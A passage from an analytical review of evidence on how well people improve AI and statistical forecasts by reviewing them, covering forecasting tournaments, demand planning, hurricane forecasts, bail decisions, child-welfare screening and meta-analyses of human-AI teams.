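| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the interval beside it follows from the p-value given there, 0.935. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% probability, the bots typically gave it about 57%. At a score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 69.8%.

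The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and early 2026. The further change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784), and the summer interval is wide enough to include a modest lead for either side.

Individual rankings still favor the professionals. They took nine of the top ten places in spring and six of the top ten, including the top four, in summer. The teams were nearly level. The professionals probably had a larger advantage individually because each could see the others' forecasts, so their individual forecasts already had some of the benefit of teamwork, while the bots gained that benefit only when Metaculus pooled them. Pooling weaker bots did not help, however. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

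In spring, the professionals beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Anyone who counted only wins would have thought the professionals much stronger than their average score showed.

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, but its rankings are easy to misread. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, reports that one of the site's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 Cup. It was also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. More specialized bots have done better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup that August, while it was still running. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems.

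### Likely parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated data such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions from prediction platforms, where a crowd's trades or forecasts produce a probability.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's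 system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there is too little data to tell them apart. The institute considers parity likely and says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied a week later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes three main objections:

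- The human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving.
- The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work.
- Many of the questions suit machines. Even the market questions include some that sports databases or climate records can help answer, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

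The institute had already acknowledged part of the first objection. The AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published results by early December.

The adjustment can make the published scores confusing. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, Dominus (2026) found that the superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The index fell because a reference value in its formula rose as the pool of questions got harder. This would mislead anyone who compared scores from different months, but it does not change how forecasters rank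 on a given day.

The professionals in the Metaculus contests forecast recently, on the same questions as the bots, and could discuss them, which addresses much of the second objection. Good Judgment cited those contests as evidence that professionals lead by a large margin, as they did in 2025 but not in 2026. Neither competition tests how well people update a forecast over several months.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who pointed out that, with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. Chance could explain a single narrow win, but it does not easily explain why systems from different companies all came close, or why Metaculus found a similar result.

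The choice of questions matters most for the analyst. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in November, Alexander (2026) takes it as settled that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, but not on conditional ones, such as how likely a clash is if the government closes a border crossing. The institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. Its staff told Alexander that AI had probably improved but still trailed top superforecasters.

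People and AI also fail on some of the same subjects. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, that year. AI then solved one. A reviewer who agreed with the model's 5% estimate could not have corrected it.

### What an equally accurate person can add

Parity means that a person and an AI are about equally accurate when they forecast separately. It doesn't establish whether the person can improve the AI's forecast, which depends on how much the two disagree and who is right when they do.

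For simple averaging, the arithmetic is exact. Let S_m and S_h be the average Brier scores of the model and the human on the 0-to-1 scale, and let D² be the average squared difference between their forecasts. The average of the two forecasts then scores

(S_m + S_h)/2 − D²/4

If two forecasters each have a Brier score of 0.10 and their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, the average of their forecasts scores 0.0975. If they typically differ by 20 points, it scores 0.09. Averaging the forecasts of two equally accurate forecasters improves the score unless their forecasts are identical, but the gain is small when they mostly agree.

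If the person is less accurate than the model, averaging their forecasts beats using the model alone only when the person's Brier score is worse by less than D²/2, where D is the typical difference between the two forecasts. The person's score can be worse by up to 0.005 when the forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, and by up to 0.02 when they differ by 20.

The same reasoning applies when an AI is the weaker source. *AIA Forecaster* found that a system from the investment firm Bridgewater was less accurate than the prices on active prediction markets. But combining the system's forecasts with those prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, so the forecasts must have contained some information that the prices lacked.

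The venture tournament mentioned earlier had the opposite result. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, 20 language models compared pairs of technology projects from a set of 30 that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. The researchers used these choices to rank the projects by how much each was likely to raise, and compared the models with 346 managers and three investors with business degrees. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final amounts, compared with 0.45 for the best investor's. The model put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, and the investor about 60%. Combining their rankings gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's alone.

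This could just mean that the investor got too much weight. But if the combination was roughly an equal average, its correlation of 0.67 implies that the two rankings correlated at about 0.58 with each other, and even the best possible weights would barely have improved on the model's 0.74. The investor's ranking was informative on its own but apparently added almost nothing to the model's.

That is perhaps unsurprising, because everyone worked from the same standard summaries. The investors had no private information, such as a call from a colleague who had met the founders. The researchers also combined the rankings afterwards, so no investor saw the model's choices or had a chance to change them. With only 30 projects, all of these correlations are imprecise.

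Accuracy here also depends on how it is measured. The managers' pooled ranking had a correlation of only 0.19, but their top five projects raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. The managers ordered the mediocre projects badly but still spotted most of the big successes, which is what an investor would care about.

### Forecasting with an assistant

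People who can question an AI, rather than only see its numerical forecast, may use it to fill gaps in their own knowledge. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 991 people, who each answered six forecasting questions and could consult a chatbot throughout.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three assistants. Two used GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model when the trial took place in November 2023. The researchers instructed one of these to reason like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group's assistant was an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

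People with either GPT-4-Turbo assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Surprisingly, the deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. An early version of the paper, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), reports that the good assistant's own predictions were more accurate than the bad one's, so the benefit cannot have come only from copying accurate numbers.

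The type of question may explain this. All six required forecasting a quantity about five weeks ahead, such as the computing power of the Bitcoin network or the number of commercial flights operating worldwide on December 31. Most people have little idea whether such figures run to thousands or millions. An assistant that gives roughly the right size could prevent enormous errors, even if it is overconfident about the details. The border analyst already knows that her answer lies between 0% and 100%, so she has less to gain from such help.

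The size of the benefit is also uncertain because outliers on one question had a large effect on the results. Without that question, the gain was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one, so the assistants appear similar only if that question, one of six, is included. The researchers say the result needs further testing.

These gains come from comparing people who had a strong assistant with people who had a weak one. Like most of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, they are not measured against the AI alone. They are therefore good evidence that an AI can help ordinary forecasters, but not that the forecasters improved on the AI.

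### Adjusting a market price

ForecastBench's market questions come closer to the analyst's task because the question set includes the platform's price, which, like the model's 70%, is a probability given without reasons. An entrant can submit that price unchanged or adjust it. The reviewers are mostly AI systems, but the superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

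Dominus tested whether entrants forecast more accurately than the market price. The analysis subtracted the market's Brier score from that of each entry with at least 50 market questions whose outcomes were known. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests.

Adjustments can easily do this much harm. If a forecast is well calibrated, changing it for reasons unrelated to the outcome raises its expected Brier score by the square of the change. Moving a forecast from 70% to 55% on a hunch therefore adds 0.0225 to its expected score. The market's score was only about 0.077, so adjustments of that size would make it nearly 30% worse.

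The comparison is harsh on entrants because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while the price they had seen was ten days older and somewhat less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084. The 527 entries may also include test runs in which ForecastBench withheld the price from its own models. A fairer comparison uses the score an entrant would have received by submitting the older price. Dominus estimates that 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard (75%) did no better than that, although this count includes no significance test.

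The analysis is pseudonymous, which is a reason for caution, but it uses public data and links to its code, and its main index figures follow from the benchmark's scoring formula. It reports that 437 entries did significantly worse before the correction for multiple tests and 442 after it. A correction should not increase the number, so the two counts must use different tests or cut-offs, but a difference of five entries does not affect the conclusion.

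In a separate experiment, ForecastBench ran its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, the models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it lowered their score.

Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) came close to showing a real improvement over the market. Dominus argues that these p-values need no correction because others had singled out both entries beforehand. That argument is weak for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had scored so well on the same benchmark, but stronger for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start.

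The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.083 on 57 questions, an error 17% lower than the market's 0.100 on the day they forecast. This is some of the best evidence that skilled people can improve a supplied forecast. But it comes from a single day of forecasting, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.002 to 0.035. The score is also for the median of a group drawn from 39 people, so a typical member may have improved on the market less or not at all.

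Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US interest rate decisions about as well as the market. The system's written reasons show that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, and the company has an interest in choosing favorable examples.

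The market data also give some support to selective review. Entrants did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%, and worst when it was close to 0% or 100%. About half of the questions had a price within five percentage points of one of those extremes, where even a well-reasoned change could improve a forecast only slightly, but a bad one could make it much worse.

A market price differs from a strong AI's forecast because it may miss news that an AI would find, or already include what the superforecasters know. None of these tournaments and trials gave skilled forecasters a strong AI's probability to edit and then scored the edited forecast against the original. Such a trial would need to score each person's edits as well as the group's median, because the official who receives the border warning gets one analyst's figure.

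## Records of people overriding models at work

In many workplaces, skilled people edit a model's output every day, and some workplaces keep both the original and edited figures. These records are harder to interpret than an experiment because nobody chooses at random which outputs people may change. But they cover people doing their ordinary jobs, often with private information that tournament volunteers lack.

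### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists were comparing professional judgment with formulas long before AI advice became common. Meehl's 1954 book, the source of the broken-leg example, was an early landmark. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled studies of predictions about human health and behavior. It compared clinical prediction, in which a person combines the data in her head, with mechanical prediction, in which a formula or table does.

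Mechanical prediction was on average about 10% more accurate than prediction by clinicians. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

These figures compare clinicians and formulas working separately, so they don't measure the effect of review. But they suggest that someone who freely replaces a formula's answers with her own will lose accuracy more often than she gains it.

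### Demand forecasts

Companies that make or sell goods forecast each product's sales and soon learn the actual figures. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies. Software projected each product's sales from its past sales. Staff from marketing, sales, production and forecasting then met to review the projections and changed some, for example because of a coming promotion or news about a customer.

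On average, people's changes to the models' outputs improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. Downward changes were much more likely to help than upward ones.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that the companies changed 19% of the 66,068 forecasts overall. Three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts, while a retailer changed 8% of its weekly forecasts in one product group and 14% in another.

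The table shows the median error, as a percentage of actual sales, before and after the changes. The last two columns give the share of changes that moved the forecast in the right direction. A change counts as small if it was below the median size for that company and direction.

| Changes | Software's error | Error after the change | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction |
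|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

Fildes and colleagues treat the size of a change as a rough sign of how reliable the planners thought their information was. A planner who knows that a large customer has left will cut the forecast sharply, while one with a vague feeling about the market may only trim it. Small changes also can't improve a forecast much. If they go the right way 55% of the time, they reduce the average error by at most a tenth of their own size, because the other 45% add to it. The retailer's planners got the direction right in fewer than half of their small upward changes.

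Optimism helps explain why upward changes did worse. Planners tended to raise forecasts too far and to lower them slightly too little. Lowering a forecast too little still reduces the error, but raising it too far can increase it. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units and the company sells 80. A planner who cut the forecast to 90 has halved the error. If the company instead sells 120 and the planner had raised the forecast to 160, she was right to expect higher sales but has doubled the error. A change reduces the error only if actual sales fall beyond the halfway point between the old forecast and the new one.

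About 47% of the manufacturers' downward changes were in the right direction but too small, compared with 34% of their upward changes. At the retailer, 51% of upward changes were in the wrong direction and another 32% were in the right direction but too large. The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error but raised the average error, with extreme values removed, from 29% to 40%, so a minority of those changes must have caused most of the harm.

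The study measures error as a percentage of actual sales, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Forecasting 100 when sales are 50 counts as a 100% error, but forecasting 50 when sales are 100 counts as only 50%. The counts of changes that went the wrong way don't have this problem, and they also show that planners were worse at raising forecasts than at lowering them.

After a wrong-way change, a third of the manufacturers' next changes also went the wrong way, and the figure was 43% when the next change was upward. This suggests that planners were not just predicting increases too early, since they should then seldom have been wrong again in the following period.

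The software was also a weak baseline. Where the retailer's planners lowered a forecast, they cut the median error from 25.0% to 20.9%, but repeating the latest sales figure would have given an error of 14.7%. Some of the planners' apparent skill there came from partly correcting a poor model.

### Rain and temperature forecasts

Some of the best evidence that experts can improve on models comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters handle many cases and learn the outcome within days. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), by Novak, Bailey and colleagues, examined the record of a US government center that issues national forecasts.

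Over two decades, the forecasters' threat scores for rainfall of at least an inch in a day were 20% to 40% higher than those of the two main American models. The threat score is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. The forecasters scored 5% to 15% higher than the stronger European model. They kept their lead as the models improved. Novak and colleagues estimated that the main American global model would need about 13 more years to match the forecasters' 2012 score for the next day's rain.

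The forecasters improved temperature forecasts too. They started from an automatic forecast, which was the American model's output after statistical correction. Their small changes reduced the forecast's error by about 5%, and their rarer changes of 8°F or more reduced it by about 15%. As in the demand study, people helped more when they had reason to make a large change.

However, the forecasters lost this advantage when compared with better automatic forecasts. An automatic rainfall forecast that combined many models and corrected their known biases came out about an hour before the forecasters' own. In 2012 it scored about as well as theirs, even for rainfall of three inches or more. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, a bias-corrected average of many runs of the European model was significantly more accurate than the forecasters.

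This suggests that much of the forecasters' gain over single models came from blending several models and correcting for their faults, which a formula could do just as well. The comparison with the combined forecasts covers only two years and two kinds of weather. It also does not show whether forecasters beat the formula in rare cases, such as an unusual snowstorm, where there are few past examples on which to base a statistical correction.

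Novak and colleagues recommend that forecasters start from the most accurate automatic forecast and change it only when they are confident. They report that the center's forecasters had recently increased their lead over the European model in predicting rainfall, and, based on experience, they credit this partly to that approach.

### Hurricane forecasts since AI models arrived

AI weather models have raised the baseline again. They learn patterns from decades of past weather, whereas traditional models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. The US weather agency launched its own global AI model, based on Google DeepMind's GraphCast, in December 2025, according to a conference poster by Shi (2026).

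Hurricane records are the clearest recent evidence of what forecasters still add. The National Hurricane Center, a different US center from the one Novak studied, forecasts each storm's position and wind speed every six hours. In 2025 it began using AI models in real time. The National Weather Service describes a season of experimentation in which forecasters gradually adopted the new models.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compared that season's official forecasts with the models' in *Forecast Verification Report*. These are the average errors in forecast storm position, in nautical miles, for the official forecasts and a DeepMind hurricane model.

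| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The forecasters had an excellent year by earlier standards. In the Atlantic they outperformed the leading corrected combination of models at every interval except five days. But accepting DeepMind's track forecast unchanged would have reduced their error by 18% at three days in the Atlantic and by 27% at four days in the eastern Pacific.

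This comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters. Nobody knew in advance which of a dozen or so models would do best, and DeepMind's was missing for the first few storms, which the table leaves out. A forecaster had little reason to give a new model heavy weight before it had a record. The samples are also small. At five days, there are only 59 forecasts for the Atlantic and 49 for the eastern Pacific, many for the same storms.

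By 2026 the model had a record from its first season, and it continued to outperform the official forecasts. In preliminary figures up to September 6, its five-day track errors were as much as 30% lower than theirs (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). The first season's result is therefore unlikely to have been luck.

Some of the gap may be deliberate. A model's track can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, while forecasters prefer gradual changes because officials need a steady forecast to plan an evacuation. Local 10 reports that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had smaller errors overall than the official forecast but jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had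 settled on the right track sooner. But a formula could also smooth a model's successive forecasts, so steadiness may not require human adjustment.

Forecasters did better on wind speed. In 2025 their errors were about the same as DeepMind's in the Atlantic and smaller at every interval in the eastern Pacific (10.3 knots against 11.5 at two days, for example). They also predicted rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, better than the real-time models did. Cangialosi and colleagues scored these predictions with the threat score formula, so forecasters couldn't do well just by predicting rapid intensification more often.

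That comparison covers 2023 to 2025 but includes DeepMind's model only for 2025. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) shows a separate analysis of 2025, in which DeepMind's system gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead but performed poorly at shorter range. A forecaster's advantage may therefore be greatest within about a day, when she can study fresh observations of the storm.

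Knowing which model to distrust also matters. The European center's AI model predicted storm tracks very well in 2025 but had no skill at predicting wind speed, because it was trained on coarse data in which storms were too weak. A forecaster who knew this could ignore its wind speeds. But the fault was consistent enough to correct automatically, and in August 2026 the center introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 storms.

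CIRA (2026), a research institute that works with the hurricane center, reports that the two are rebuilding the center's standard automatic combinations of forecasts to include DeepMind's. Forecasters who start from these combinations should become more accurate even if they get no better at adjusting them, so a fair measure of human review will have to use the new combinations as the baseline.

### When the decision hides the outcome

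When a bail judge detains a defendant, no one can learn how the defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes, or labels, are known only for the people judges chose to release. Weather forecasts don't have this problem, because a storm's path doesn't depend on the forecast.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 70 of the same 100 defendants, and agree on releasing 60. The judge also releases 10 whom the algorithm would have detained, and 3 of these miss court. She detains another 10 whom the algorithm would have released, and how many of them would have missed court can't be known from the court's records. Her overrides added two missed appearances if 1 of them would have missed court, but prevented two if 5 would have.

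Released defendants with the same risk scores may not show how these 10 would have behaved, because the judge may have detained the 10 for something the score left out, such as signs of a serious drug problem. Assuming that they would have behaved the same way means assuming that her private information was worthless, and whether it was is the question at issue.

Angelova and colleagues relied on the nearly random assignment of cases, which gives each judge a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that, among defendants whom the algorithm would release, judges who release 70% see misconduct by 12% of those they release, judges who release 80% see 13%, and judges who release 90% see 14%. The trend suggests that the rate would be 15% for a judge who released all of these defendants, as the algorithm would.

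The researchers repeated this estimate with many cut-offs on the risk score, to match each judge's release rate. The estimate is least certain above the most lenient judge's release rate, from 90% to 100% in the example. Several ways of extending the trend gave similar results, as did a method that stopped at the most lenient judge's rate and calculated upper and lower limits for the remaining defendants.

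### Which judges improved on the algorithm

Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the usual rate, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. The result was similar whether Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only new violent crimes.

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm were hard to identify from their backgrounds. They resembled the other judges in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, and were neither especially strict nor especially lenient, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so their override rates would not have identified them, and they did so for defendants who looked similar on paper.

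The difference seems to lie in how the judges used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own release decisions from the recorded facts, imitating the part of their judgment that those facts could explain. The better judges outperformed their imitations, so whatever else influenced them must have been useful. The weaker judges did worse than their imitations, which means the unexplained part of their decisions was mostly noise.

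Some of the noise had identifiable sources. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors that predicted more. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable benefit. In a survey about setting money bail, they attached more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

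Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive, but it could still help a court decide what to teach its judges. Estimates of the judges' skill could also help the court decide whose overrides to allow, since a single rule for every judge would either allow many harmful overrides or block the useful ones.

### What else changes a judge's overrides

A judge may also change how often she overrides an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides* that this happened even when the algorithm's risk predictions stayed the same.

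The judges had therefore learned nothing new about the defendants' risk. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For example, a judge might worry less about being blamed for releasing someone if the official advice was to release him.

Elections can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Closer agreement with an algorithm is therefore not good evidence of better decisions, even when judges have a strong reason to avoid mistakes.

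A randomized trial avoids some of these difficulties. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a pretrial risk score only in randomly selected cases. Random selection makes the two groups of defendants alike on average, so about the same share of each would misbehave if released.

This lets researchers measure the effect of showing the score without knowing what each detained defendant would have done. Suppose the judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants in each group. Of those released, 120 misbehave in the group without scores and 100 in the group with scores. With scores, the judge must then have detained about 20 more people who would have misbehaved and released about 20 more who would not.

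In the actual trial, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A later analysis found no significant improvement in their accuracy, and suggested that following the score alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The trial could only set limits on how accurate the score alone would have been, because no group of defendants had their cases decided that way.

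This appears to contradict the finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm. One possible reason is that the Wisconsin analysis tested the recommendations as they stood, including how often they favored release. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at equal release rates, which removes any harm from a badly chosen cut-off. The courts and scores also differed, and a weaker score is easier for a judge to beat.

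### Hiring and medical guidelines

Employers face the same problem of hidden outcomes, since they never learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could overrule a job test. According to Angelova and colleagues, managers who often overruled the test made worse hires overall.

The finding is evidence against the idea that managers mostly overruled the test because they had noticed something valuable in an applicant. If they had, those who overruled it more often should have hired better people, or at least no worse. But the finding compares managers, so it doesn't show that every override was a mistake. A manager who overruled the test twice a year for excellent reasons would count as having a low override rate.

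Evidence on doctors who depart from guidelines is mixed. Abaluck and others (2021), cited by Angelova and colleagues, studied guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They found that differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Yet Finkelstein and others (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less than other patients do. Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't fit, or they may just be more confident about ignoring it. These results apply only loosely to opaque models, because guidelines are simpler than most models and a doctor can usually read the reasons for them.

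### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

The best-known evidence in favor of human overrides comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova. It concerns a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports to investigate, with the help of a score that estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For the highest scores, investigation was the default, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

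A technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of the score's inputs, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later worked out the correct scores, which let them compare how staff responded to right and wrong scores.

Staff changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow wrong scores than correct ones, even when an override required a supervisor's approval, whereas a fully automatic system would have acted on every wrong score.

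The staff heard what the caller said, which the tool did not use, and they could look at a family's records for themselves. If a score seemed low for a family with a long and serious history, they had a reason to doubt it without knowing how the software worked.

The screeners may not have realized that a particular score was faulty. If a screener forms her own view of each call, and that view usually matches the correct score, she will disagree with faulty scores more often than with correct ones, even if she never suspects a fault. Her judgment protects against some of the errors either way, but she would report the fault so that someone could repair it only if she explicitly suspected one.

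The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, whether or not it predicted what happened to the child. Even a correctly calculated score could be a poor guide to a family's risk, and if staff decided not to investigate a report, the county might never learn whether the child was in danger. The findings therefore show that staff could reject some miscalculated scores, but not that their overrides made decisions more accurate overall than relying on a working tool would have.

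Keeping a reviewer to guard against faults may be sensible even if she slightly worsens a working model's output. Suppose review lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point when the model works and raises it by 20 points when the model is faulty. Review then improves average accuracy if faults affect more than 1 case in 21. An automatic check that recalculates a sample of scores might catch the same faults at less cost, but only if someone has anticipated that kind of fault.

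### What the better reviewers knew

The successful reviewers in these records usually knew facts about a case that the model did not use. Demand planners knew about promotions, screeners had heard the caller, and the better judges paid attention to mental health and money. Hurricane forecasters can study new observations, although a model may include some of them a few hours later.

Extra information helps a reviewer improve on a model only if the reviewer can judge how much it should change the model's output. The weaker judges, like the stronger ones, saw defendants in court, and the retailer's planners could have known about promotions when they raised forecasts that should have stayed the same or fallen.

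Some of this information, such as a coming promotion or a defendant's need for drug treatment, could go into the model instead. A caller's hesitant account of what happened next door is harder to turn into a database entry.

A colleague's report to the border analyst that troops have gone home is like what the screeners heard on the telephone. A false alarm on a different border last week is more like the arrest that led the weaker judges to detain other defendants. It may be just as vivid as the colleague's report, but it is little help in judging whether this 70% is too high.

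## Controlled experiments on people reviewing AI advice

In a controlled experiment, the researchers know the right answer to every case and decide at random who sees the AI's advice, so they can measure the effect of the advice directly. This is rarely possible with workplace records. But the tasks are often artificial, and many participants have never done the job being studied.

### Which partner is better to begin with

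The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of the experiments tested some form of review.

Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples, so it puts accuracy, error and quality ratings on one scale. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower than the better partner.

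The average combines opposite results. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, the two together did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). When the person was better, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Two tasks from a single study illustrate this difference, with the same AI accuracy, screen layout and pool of participants in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
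|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Per 100 hotel reviews, people overruled the AI four more times when it was right than when it was wrong. Per 100 birds, they corrected 17 more of its answers than they spoiled, so they must have caught at least 17 of its 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits these two tasks. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding that the AI is wrong.

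The split matters more as models improve. If the AI had correctly identified 95% of the birds, the same people would have been less accurate than the AI. The loss of 0.54 is a better guide than the overall average for anyone reviewing a model more accurate than they are.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). Deciding how to respond to a 70% warning is this type of task. Combinations seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that estimate comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

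Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, which might have meant the losses were fading. However, the team's 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI found a loss again. The figure of −0.35 shrinks to −0.20 without 8 outlying experiments out of 54, but remains statistically significant.

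AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the newer analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, as did a second AI. The second AI agreed with 83% to 90% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong figures, but the samples were too small to rule out errors. The team also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, but treats this finding as exploratory.

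### Whether feedback helps

People may use AI advice badly in experiments because they usually don't find out when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Participants learned the correct answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 papers.

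The table gives the pooled difference between the combination and the better partner, so positive figures mean complementarity.

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

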